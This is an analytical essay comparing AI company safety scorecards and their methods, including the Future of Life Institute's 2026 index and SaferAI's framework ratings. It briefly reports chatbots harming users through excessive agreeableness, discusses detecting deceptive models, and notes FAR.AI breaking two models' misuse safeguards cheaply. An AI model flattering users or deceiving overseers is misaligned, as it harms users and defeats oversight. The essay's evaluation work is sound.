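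OpenAI named five outside organisations that tested GPT-5.5, including government institutes in the US and the UK, as well as individual red-teamers. The longest continuous access lasted two to three weeks, and some testers got a version without trained refusals. OpenAI offers to pay testers regardless of what they find, though some decline payment. Testers must keep what they learn before the release confidential unless OpenAI approves publication. OpenAI also disclosed that the outside tests finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company.

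Google DeepMind paid three firms to run tests, gave them up to three weeks, and had the final say over the published summary. Meta named eight outside organisations that had helped with testing or related biosecurity work, and reported that the tests were complete before broad internal use. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no such tests. The sheet has nothing of substance on the other four companies.

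A reviewer reads this alongside five other indicators. One of them, on independent review of a company's own safety tests, is marked "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. The reviewer then uses a short scale to grade the whole domain. An A requires comprehensive evaluations with independent review. A B allows limited external review, a C means little external input, a D means none, and an F means no credible assessment.

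The average grades were C+ for Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, D+ for Meta, D- for xAI and F for the rest. Meta's grade is hard to explain from this indicator, since a D is supposed to mean no external review and Meta had named eight outside organisations. Perhaps the reviewers did not regard paid contractors as independent, or thought Meta's other evidence was weak. Anthropic had far fewer outside testers than OpenAI, and one reviewer complained of its "minimal external footprint", but both received a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so the averages cannot be traced further.

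Another problem is that each letter on the scale combines the quality of the tests, the amount of outside review and the danger of the model. An A requires "no serious harm potential", so a company whose model could do serious harm can't strictly earn one, however well it tests the model. A company with excellent internal tests but no outside review would fit parts of several grade descriptions, so two reviewers could reasonably give it different grades on the same facts.

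Even the institute's summary doesn't fully match the sheet. It describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal deployment, but according to the sheet, Meta also disclosed this and gave a better answer. The sheets are the most useful part of the index and the place to check what a company did.

### The results of summer 2026

These are the grades as the Future of Life Institute published them in July 2026.

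| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
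| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The gaps between the three groups of companies are large. DeepMind, in third place, is 0.69 points ahead of Meta, and Meta is 0.44 ahead of Z.ai. Z.ai and Alibaba are practically tied.

The overall letters depend heavily on rounding. A C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B-, but the published letters all fit a rule of rounding down. Rounding to the nearest grade would give six of the nine companies a better letter. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI would get a C+, and only Mistral would fail. The institute seems to have had trouble with the rounding, since its text gives OpenAI a C+ and its table gives it a C. Rounding down is legitimate, but the headline that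 no company did better than a C+ depends on it.

Existential safety is the weakest domain however the grades are rounded. The AI Safety Index states in its text that no company exceeded a C-, but the best grade in its table is a D+. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leading companies, which scored above the others because of their research and support for outside researchers. A D+ here therefore mainly reflects research and doesn't mean that a company has a barely adequate plan for controlling very powerful AI.

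One reviewer argued that companies rely too much on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". Finding out that a model is deceptive doesn't stop it from doing harm. But a company can't respond to deception it hasn't noticed, so the criticism applies most to a company that has no plan for responding to the deception it finds. Another reviewer thought alignment was also inadequate as a main strategy, since some chatbots had arguably harmed users by being too agreeable.

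### Average or lowest grade?

Averaging lets a company offset a failure in one domain with good grades elsewhere. A company with an A in five domains and an F in existential safety would score 20/6 = 3.33, a B+. Few people who worry about catastrophe would give a B+ to a company that had no idea how to control the systems it was trying to build, even if it was open, well governed and thorough about present risks.

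If a company's overall grade were instead its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The usual argument for such a rule is that strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another. For example, publishing system prompts won't help if a company has no way of stopping a dangerous model.

The argument works better for some comparisons than for others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. It tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. An attacker can choose among models and will pick the easiest, so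 the lowest score matters most in this comparison.

The six domains of the index aren't alternatives in that way. Under the lowest-grade rule, a company that kept its models under excellent control but told the public almost nothing would get an F, which would be a fair criticism of its secrecy but a poor estimate of the danger it posed. Good practice in one domain can also make up for weakness in another, as when outside testers catch something the company's own tests missed.

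Every company's lowest grade in the table equals its existential safety grade, so the rule would also discard the other five domains. Six companies would tie at the bottom, including Meta, which has published a safety framework, and DeepSeek, which hasn't. Meta's overall grade would stay at F even if it improved its whistleblowing protection. The whole ranking would depend on four indicators in the domain where experts disagree most about what good practice would look like.

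A compromise is to give existential safety more weight without letting it decide everything. If it counted for half of the total and the other five domains shared the rest equally, a company's new score would be

$$S' = 0.6\,S + 0.4\,e$$

where *S* is its published score and *e* its existential safety score. Only the letter for *e* is public, so the result is a range. Anthropic would fall to between 2.1 and 2.3, OpenAI to about 1.9 or 2.0, and DeepMind to between 1.6 and 1.7. The order would stay the same.

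The average is reasonable for a company deciding what to improve, or a journalist comparing companies. The existential safety grade is a better guide than any average to whether a company is ready to build much more powerful AI, and it would be sensible to print it next to the overall grade. The lowest-grade rule suits a minimum standard, where each requirement must be met separately, but it needs a passing grade in each domain, which the index doesn't define.

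### What the institute tells companies to do

The Future of Life Institute says companies can follow its recommendations to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". This is clearly true of some recommendations. The institute asks Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba to publish a safety framework, which five of the nine companies have already done. It also asks the three Chinese companies to publish a whistleblowing policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI have.

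Other recommendations would cost little money but take power away from a company's leaders. The institute wants OpenAI's leaders to give up their ability to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. It wants DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and make clear which body can stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. It also wants Meta to have an audit of how it applies its framework, and to treat dissenters in line with its written policy. At the time, Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a memoir.

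A third kind of recommendation is much harder to carry out. The institute wants Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta to replace vague danger thresholds with measurable ones. That is good advice where a reliable measurement exists, but a company that picks a number without one only appears precise. The institute also wants Anthropic to reverse its retreat from its pause commitment, which Karnofsky says could mean stopping development for years.

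The recommendations for the lower-ranked companies are less tailored. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek received the same three recommendations, word for word, although Z.ai had answered the survey and its chief executive had called for a ban on superintelligence. The AI Safety Index also attributed all three companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation, which can't explain much of the 0.4-point gap between DeepSeek and the other two. xAI received more specific recommendations, which were to build a substantial safety team, test for AI that can do AI research, and connect its danger thresholds to deployment decisions.

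### Who is grading

The index's panel is independent, but the Future of Life Institute, which chose the panel and the indicators, is not neutral about AI. Axios notes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. One reviewer, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Another, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. On the institute's page for the index, Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous".

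People who are worried about a danger can still judge precautions against it, and a panel without them would lack much of the relevant expertise. A pessimistic panel is more likely to give every company low grades than to favour one over another, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute grades. Unfortunately, the institute's strongest claims are about the absolute level of safety, such as that even the best companies fall far short of what is adequate.

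Two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) own projects. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it had endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, an open letter the institute organised. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The indicator's description mentions only a broad coalition of signatories, though an entry on Z.ai elsewhere in the institute's sheets calls the letter "the FLI's superintelligence statement".

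The survey indicator is defensible, because it is useful for a company to explain its practices to outsiders. The indicator on the statement is much weaker. A careful developer could oppose a ban, perhaps because it thought other countries would ignore one, and signing an open letter doesn't make any model safer. The institute argues that endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint, but the only leader of a graded company to sign was Peng Zhang of Z.ai, which got a D in the domain. Six employees of Anthropic, five of DeepMind and four of OpenAI also signed.

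Neither indicator can have affected the scores much, but grades were so close to the boundaries that even a small change could alter a letter. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, going from an F to an A on one of them would add 4/60, or about 0.07, to a company's total. Under that assumption, xAI would have avoided its failing grade by answering the survey, as it had for the previous edition, and Anthropic would have reached a B- if its leaders had endorsed the statement. The second indicator would be easy to drop, and the index would be more credible without it.

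A single reviewer could also affect a company's overall grade. The institute doesn't publish how many reviewers graded each domain. If it was three, one reviewer raising a company's grade in one domain by a full letter would raise its total by 1/18, or about 0.06. That would have been enough to give OpenAI a C+, which it missed by 0.02. Publishing the reviewers' grades without their names would at least show how often they disagreed.

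The institute's staff, rather than the reviewers, make some of the judgements. They scored the quality of whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, and gave the panel the results. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. The staff gave a zero wherever they had no information, so Z.ai, which had skipped that part of the survey, got zero on all 29 items.

### What the evidence can and can't support

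The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell secrecy from bad practice, as with that zero, because companies control what they disclose. The institute can't verify most of what companies report and has to assume it is true. It can't see what they spend on security, and it admits that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture. A company with a weak culture and a good policy department will probably score higher than it should.

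The index also mostly grades models that the public can use. The sheet on dangerous capability evaluations leaves out internal deployment because too little is known about it. Anthropic's entries cover Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic already had the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. This is a serious gap for readers worried about what companies do with their strongest models internally. The survey includes three questions on internal deployment, but four of the companies didn't answer the survey.

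A good grade for testing isn't evidence that the model is safe. DeepMind got its C+ for risk assessment partly for its work on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two models whose safeguards FAR.AI broke for under $300. These findings are compatible because the grade covers how well DeepMind examined the model, while FAR.AI tested how well the safeguards worked. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores don't certify how individual models perform in use.

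The benchmark results, which look like the most objective evidence in the index, have gaps and at least one apparent error. Meta's Muse Spark had no results on any of the four sets of benchmarks, so its D- for current harms must rest on other evidence, such as its record on children's safety. On Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which averages five tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro is listed with 0.00 on a test of social bias and 0.87 overall, which is only possible if the average leaves out the zero. Mistral's average of 0.67 includes its score of 0.14 on the same test, and would be about 0.8 without it. Gemini's zero may well come from how it formatted its answers, since the test accepts only exact matches, but both companies should get the same treatment. Mistral would probably still have done badly in the domain, because it was also far behind on Stanford's other benchmark.

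Large companies face a different disadvantage, because a group with a hundred thousand employees will have more workplace misconduct complaints than a start-up. The evidence on DeepMind's reporting culture includes the case of a Google sales employee in London who said the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager's sexual misconduct. A tribunal dismissed her claims, and the case involved neither AI nor DeepMind's own managers. Alibaba's entry is about a sexual assault complaint from 2021. Such cases may still reveal something about how a company treats people who speak up.

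Mistral raised another objection, telling Axios that the index penalises open models such as its own, which let customers build in the safety controls they need. It added that leaving a handful of companies to decide "behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is itself a risk. The objection has some merit. One indicator counts against companies that release the weights of their best models, because users can remove the safeguards, and no indicator gives credit for letting any researcher examine a model.

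Releasing weights doesn't explain Mistral's last place, though. Z.ai also releases the weights of its best model, and it got a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F. Most of Mistral's other failing grades are for things that an open developer could do as easily as a closed one. For example, Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, although it promised one at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Most outsiders can test open models only after release, when it is too late to take the weights back.

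### Comparing editions

The Future of Life Institute publishes the index twice a year, but as of early December it seems not to have released an edition since July 2026. The grades therefore don't cover what companies did in the second half of the year.

The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum, reports that Anthropic got a C and the other five a D+ or lower. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said then that the purpose was "not to shame anybody", which seems inconsistent with the current aim of reputational pressure.

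For seven companies, the Future of Life Institute's scores from July 2025 can be set beside those from July 2026.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

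Six of the seven improved, yet the 2026 edition concludes that companies are moving backward in several respects. Both could be true, because companies published more frameworks and test results during the year, which raises a score, but weakened some of the promises in them. Reviewers may also expect more as models become more dangerous, in which case a company has to improve just to keep its grade. Readers can't tell from the scores alone how much of a change is due to companies' conduct and how much to reviewers' expectations.

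The comparison with the December 2025 edition should be more reliable, because 35 of the 37 indicators and most of the panel stayed the same. Over those seven months, xAI and DeepSeek fell from a D to an F, OpenAI and Z.ai fell by a third of a grade, Meta rose by a third, and three companies kept their grades. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may have been tiny, since it missed a C+ by only 0.02. Grades for existential safety hardly changed, and Fortune (2025) reported only Ds and Fs for the December edition too. Five of nine companies answered the survey in 2026, which fits Tegmark's remark to Axios that more than half now take part, but the share was slightly higher in December, at five of eight.

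DeepSeek's grades are the best reason to be careful with trends. It got an F (0.37) in July 2025, a D (worth about 1.0) in December, and an F (0.47) the following July. For its conduct to explain this, DeepSeek would have had to improve enough to more than double its score in five months, then regress enough to lose nearly all of the gain in the next seven. In 2026 it had no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy to improve or neglect. The swing more likely came from a change in the evidence, or in how reviewers treated missing evidence. Most of the year-on-year changes in the table are smaller than that swing.

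## Scores for written safety policies, and how far the scorecards agree

Some scorecards grade only a company's published safety policy. Missing evidence is less of a problem for them, because anyone can look up the sentence that earned a mark. But a company can raise its score just by writing a better policy.

### The UK government's list and the 2023 review

In September 2023 Britain's Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Seven did so on 27 October, days before a summit at Bletchley Park, as the government announced in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The same day, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), its own list of 42 practices under nine headings. Six headings came from promises that many leading companies had made in July. The government added the other three, which cover safety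 frameworks (which it called responsible capability scaling), the prevention of misuse, and controls on training data.

Many of the practices are more specific than the statements in the expert survey. One is for a company to define its danger thresholds so precisely that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Another is to let outside evaluators fine-tune the model and test a version without its safeguards. But the UK government described the list as "a potential menu", did not require any particular combination of practices, and warned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable.

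Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored companies' policies against this menu of practices in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Fifteen people, including AI researchers, forecasters and experts on regulation, read the policies of six of the seven companies, leaving out Inflection. A company got 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 for each it might have met, and 0 for the rest, so a perfect score was 84.

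Anthropic scored 82% (a B), Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% (a C), OpenAI 74% (a C), Amazon 58% (an E) and Meta 48% (an F). OpenAI was probably one point behind DeepMind and Microsoft, since a point is worth 1.2%. The reviewers wrote that no company was meeting more than 82% of best practices, but the scores are percentages of points, and companies also got points for practices they were only possibly meeting. Anthropic could have got its 69 points by clearly meeting 34 practices and possibly meeting one more, or by clearly meeting 27 and possibly meeting the other 15.

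Safety frameworks made a large difference to scores, because only Anthropic had published one. OpenAI was still writing its own, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy. Meta lost points on security and misuse, largely because it released its model weights. None of the six companies invited outsiders to assess its training data or had properly prepared for worst-case misuse, for instance by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. All six met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took as a sign that the practice might be worded too broadly.

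Some of the lost points had little to do with safety. Anthropic did badly on training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking about its users' data. Amazon lost points partly because its answer was short. The government had asked the companies to write about nine areas, and it is unclear whether they had seen the 42 practices, which it published on the same day as their answers. The review therefore partly measured how well each company had guessed what the graders would look for. No company seems to have replied publicly to its grade.

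### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, released its first ratings in October 2024. No company scored above 4 out of 5, the mark for strong risk management, and Chow (2024) reported in TIME that xAI scored worst. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI complained that the frameworks of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't explicitly refer to the literature on risk management, which other industries had refined for decades. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which gave graders longer and more comparable documents.

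The second edition, in July 2025, used 65 criteria and a percentage scale. TIME reported scores of 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. DeepMind and Anthropic scored lower than in the first edition, while Meta rose from 14% and xAI from 0%. SaferAI said its more detailed method explained some of the changes.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, give the full rubric. It has four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

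- **Risk identification:** whether the company looks for known and unknown risks, and works out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** whether it states the most risk it will accept, and turns this into measurable thresholds, each paired with a required level of protection.
- **Risk treatment:** which security measures and safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they keep working.
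- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits them.

A criterion can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider".

These are the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave six of the twelve companies, with the median for all twelve.

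| | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Median of twelve | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best provision on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% | 51% |

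The bottom row shows that a company would score only 51% if it copied the best provision anyone had written for each criterion, which is leading practice in the strict sense. The other 49% is closer to ideal conduct, since the criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and SaferAI calls them aspirational. Governance has the largest gap between the median and best scores. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow risk committees and internal audits from banking, whereas nobody may yet know how to measure many AI risks well.

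Readers can check SaferAI's ratings, which is a major strength. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. They published all 780 scores with quotations, reasons and suggested improvements, which come to more than 100,000 words. A company that disagrees with its score can dispute a particular sentence, which isn't possible with the AI Safety Index's confidential grades.

The scores are also rough. Four companies, including OpenAI and xAI, share the top score of 50% for promising to halt development if their protections prove inadequate. OpenAI writes that it will "halt further development" at its critical thresholds, while xAI writes only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which should score lower under SaferAI's own rule. The table gives OpenAI 35% for governance, but the paper's discussion gives it 39%, which would raise its total from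 33.25% to 34.25%, the same as Anthropic's.

G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. A framework written with SaferAI's advice would naturally do well on SaferAI's criteria, so the result doesn't show that the researchers favoured G42. But SaferAI's involvement makes G42's lead over Meta and DeepMind hard to interpret.

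These scores cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the February 2026 version, which dropped the company's pause commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

### METR's list of common elements

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the same twelve companies but gives no grades. It records which of nine elements each policy contains and quotes the relevant passages, sometimes alongside the matching text from California's law and the EU's code of practice. All twelve policies contain safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Nine have capability thresholds, eight have conditions for halting development, and seven address how to bring out a model's full abilities in tests.

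A policy can cover a topic without saying much about it. METR counts xAI among the eleven companies whose policies cover the security of model weights, but SaferAI gave xAI 0% for security measures because xAI's framework states only that the company has implemented appropriate standards. Both assessments are correct about the text. Amazon, which wrote nearly three pages on security and named its encryption standards, got 74% from SaferAI.

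METR's approach suits a reader who wants to know what companies have agreed on, or a legislator looking for language that companies already accept. It avoids disputes over scoring weights, but it can't show whether a policy is any good. METR also had a stake in the subject because it introduced the idea of these policies in 2023.

### When the document and the practice differ

SaferAI will give a company a low score if its framework is vague, even if the company is careful. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME that Google did some good safety research but scored low because its policies contained few solid commitments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the ratings by SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute didn't cover all of the company's safety efforts.

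That reply is fair, but DeepMind could have described more of those efforts in its framework. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might review its decisions, but version 3.0 replaced their names with an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still do the same work, but an outsider can no longer tell from the framework. DeepMind's practice wasn't always better than its documents. Campos called its release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure".

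xAI is an example of the reverse. Its framework promised to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a company normally reports them. In the same month its SaferAI score rose to 18%. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, left them out.

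SaferAI's criteria also give credit for a process that exists on paper, even if it is poorly designed. A company can earn marks for a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors who lack the necessary skills. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say solving them would require internal documents and evidence on how well the safeguards work.

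Their main defence is that companies should make these commitments in public, so a framework that leaves them out is inadequate even if the company behaves well. They also had practical reasons to ignore research papers and model cards, which their first edition had included. Large companies publish more of these documents, and a paper may describe an experiment the company has since abandoned. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but its framework doesn't include a commitment to continue it.

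A written commitment is often the only thing outsiders can check in advance, because nobody can observe how a company will treat a model it hasn't built yet. People sometimes put this defence more strongly and say that only written commitments can be checked, but that isn't true. Anyone could see that Grok 4 had no model card, and researchers can attack a model's safeguards without reading any policy.

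Written commitments also let outsiders see when a company weakens them. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score in July 2025 partly because the company had weakened its commitments on insider threats days before releasing Claude 4. Outsiders would probably not have noticed the change if Anthropic had never written the commitments down. Campos told Semafor that writing plans down had been a big step for many companies, though many of the plans were still far from adequate.

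California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework. This gives companies a reason to avoid firm promises, which score higher than vague ones but are easier to break. Their lawyers may therefore prefer the vague wording that SaferAI marks down.

### Three rankings from July 2025

AI Lab Watch, the AI Safety Index and SaferAI all published scores in July 2025, so timing can't explain much of the difference between their scores. The table covers the five companies that all three graded.

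| Company | AI Lab Watch | AI Safety Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (27%) | 1st (2.64) | 1st (35%) |
| OpenAI | 3rd (17%) | 2nd (2.10) | 2nd (33%) |
| Google DeepMind | 2nd (21%) | 3rd (1.76) | 4th (20%) |
| Meta | 4th (5%) | 5th (1.06) | 3rd (22%) |
| xAI | 5th (3%) | 4th (1.23) | 5th (18%) |

Any two of these scorecards agree on the order of eight of the ten possible pairs of the five companies. This could be chance, since two random rankings of five companies would agree at least that well about 12% of the time.

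DeepMind beat OpenAI on AI Lab Watch mainly because it had published more safety research and got some marks for planning, where OpenAI got none. The Future of Life Institute also graded two domains that AI Lab Watch barely covers, and OpenAI did better in both, with a B to DeepMind's C+ for current harms and a C- to its D for corporate governance. Without those two domains, OpenAI's lead in the institute's index would shrink from 0.34 points to roughly 0.1, too small to mean much when the domain grades are rounded to letters. The two scorecards therefore differ mainly in whether they count benchmark results and whistleblowing policies, and hardly at all in how they rate what these companies do to prevent catastrophe.

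SaferAI ranked Meta above DeepMind because it graded only the frameworks. Meta's explains step by step how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and goes into more detail about monitoring models after release. DeepMind's contains more phrases like "if deemed necessary". On AI Lab Watch, DeepMind was far ahead because it had published more safety research and tested its models better, which SaferAI doesn't grade. Meta's detailed promises may bind it less than they seem to, since its threshold for stopping development applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model could already do the same, Meta could arguably continue development.

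Meta led DeepMind by two points in July and by one point in the later paper. Raising the weight of risk treatment from 25% to about 34%, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally, would erase the one-point lead. A July 2025 evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which follows SaferAI's criteria, gives Meta 33% for risk identification. Stelling and colleagues give it 23%, although they report that only xAI and DeepMind changed their frameworks during the analysis. A ten-point difference on one dimension moves the total by 2.5 points, which is more than Meta's lead, so the order of the two companies depends on how strictly someone read the same document.

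The index ranked xAI above Meta, mainly because xAI got a C+ for information sharing and Meta got a D. In December, the Future of Life Institute still scored xAI slightly higher, at 1.17 to Meta's 1.10.

### Shared sources

All three scorecards put Anthropic first, but they aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute's index borrows from both of the others. The institute got SaferAI's indicators and the evidence behind them, although its own reviewers decide the grades. SaferAI cites AI Lab Watch for its account of Grok 4 and xAI's abandoned thresholds. If Stein-Perlman had missed a company's research or misread a test result, the mistake could have spread to the other scorecards.

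The practices also have a common origin. Stelling and colleagues say that many of their criteria include practices that had broad support in the 2023 expert survey. Stein-Perlman cited the same survey in his list of recommendations and helped write the Leverhulme review. Jonas Schuett and Lennart Heim, two of the survey's authors, commented on that review before publication. Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who responded to the survey, later graded companies for the index.

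Some of the practices came from the companies themselves, including some of the statements in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* and six of the UK government's nine headings. When several lists recommend outside testing, for example, their agreement partly reflects the fact that OpenAI had already tried it.

None of this means that the lists are wrong. Good practices should spread from one list to the next, and it would be wasteful for every group to collect the same evidence again. The correction for repeated survey answers gives a rough idea of how much the scorecards' agreement is worth. If the errors of three scorecards had a correlation of 0.5 (a number chosen for illustration), the three together would be worth

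$$\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.5} = 1.5$$

independent scorecards.

Scorecards that share criteria can also disagree, and in DeepMind's case expert judgement made more difference than the choice of criteria. Between July and December 2025, DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues marked the new version down on several criteria because it was vaguer, and DeepMind's total stayed at 20%. The index's reviewers, using SaferAI's indicators, raised DeepMind's grade for its framework from a D+ to a C+, level with OpenAI and a full grade above Meta. They may have given more credit for the new version's wider coverage, which included manipulation and misaligned models.

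Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a policy would be better confirmation. FAR.AI's attacks on four models in 2026 are one example. Anthropic and OpenAI did better than Google and xAI, as they did in SaferAI's ratings and the index. But FAR.AI tested only one model from each company, and only its defences against misuse.

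## What the lists leave out

Lists that borrow from one another can have the same gaps. If the early lists omit a practice, a later compiler has to think of it independently, and until one does, companies get no credit for following it.

The table compares how four documents cover twelve practices. The documents are the fifty statements in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Stein-Perlman's October 2024 recommendations on the AI Lab Watch blog, the seven category descriptions of the 2025 AI Lab Watch scorecard, and the 37 indicators the Future of Life Institute used in July 2026. "Partly" means a document covers only one aspect of a practice or mentions it only in a footnote.

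| Practice | Survey, 2023 | Stein-Perlman's list, 2024 | AI Lab Watch, 2025 | AI Safety Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Precautions for internal deployment | Included | Included | Included | Partly |
| Security of model weights | Included | Included | Included | Partly |
| A plan for AGI | Partly | Included | Included | Included |
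| A company structure that can put safety first | Partly | Partly | Absent | Included |
| Safety culture | Absent | Partly | Absent | Partly |
| Whistleblower protection | Absent | Partly | Absent | Included |
| Conduct in lobbying | Absent | Included | Absent | Included |
| Limits on military use | Absent | Absent | Absent | Included |
| Public participation in decisions | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
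| Possible AI welfare | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| A way to turn back from building AGI | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |

Some of these marks are debatable. The survey gets a "partly" for an AGI plan because it included a statement that companies should publish their strategy for making AI safe, but none on what a company should do once it has AGI. Schuett and colleagues list culture as an area they covered, but the survey had no statement that companies should build a safety culture. The AI Safety Index gets a "partly" for security because it grades the measures in a company's written framework, but not the company's security spending.

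AI Lab Watch has the most gaps, but that doesn't make it the worst list, because it has the narrowest focus of the four and most of the rows are practices that at least one list omits.

### The fifty practices that respondents added

Schuett and colleagues published the fifty practices that respondents thought were missing from the survey, rewording each one to protect the person who suggested it. Only two came from more than one person: an internal review board and a merge-and-assist clause, which is a promise to stop competing with a responsible rival that gets close to AGI and to help it instead. Nobody rated the suggestions, so we don't know whether the other respondents would have supported them.

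A few of the respondents' suggestions repeated statements already in the survey, such as registering large training runs. Others appeared in later lists. Only one respondent suggested whistleblower protection in 2023, but by 2026 it accounted for three of the index's 37 indicators. One respondent wanted companies to have written plans for what they would do with an AGI, and another wanted them to track how well their models could automate AI research. Both ideas are central to Stein-Perlman's list.

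Many suggestions are still missing from all four documents. Two respondents wanted the public to have a say in how much risk is acceptable, for example through citizen assemblies. Another wanted companies to report to an international organisation committed to human rights and democratic values. Respondents also proposed capping model size, and building systems from several smaller models that communicate in English and keep logs, so that people could investigate if something went wrong.

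None of the hundred practices that respondents rated or suggested concerns lobbying or military use, although each subject has its own indicator in the 2026 index. Respondents knew the field well and had an open text box for suggestions, so asking experts what a list has left out is useful but won't find every omission.

### Why practices go missing

Security and safety culture are hard to see from outside. An opinion survey can still cover them, because respondents can agree that two people should approve critical decisions without knowing whether any company works that way, but a scorecard needs evidence of what each company does. When AI Lab Watch launched, a reader suggested grading whether companies publish enough for outsiders to judge their safety culture. Stein-Perlman, who wanted criteria that left little to judgement, asked what a company could publish to show that its culture was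 adequate, and the reader had no worked-out answer.

The same reader's more practical idea was to check whether a company reports bad news about safety as well as good news. An outsider can at least see whether a company ever publishes failed experiments. This would be an imperfect measure, since a company with more problems has more bad news to publish, but it would be better than giving up on assessing culture.

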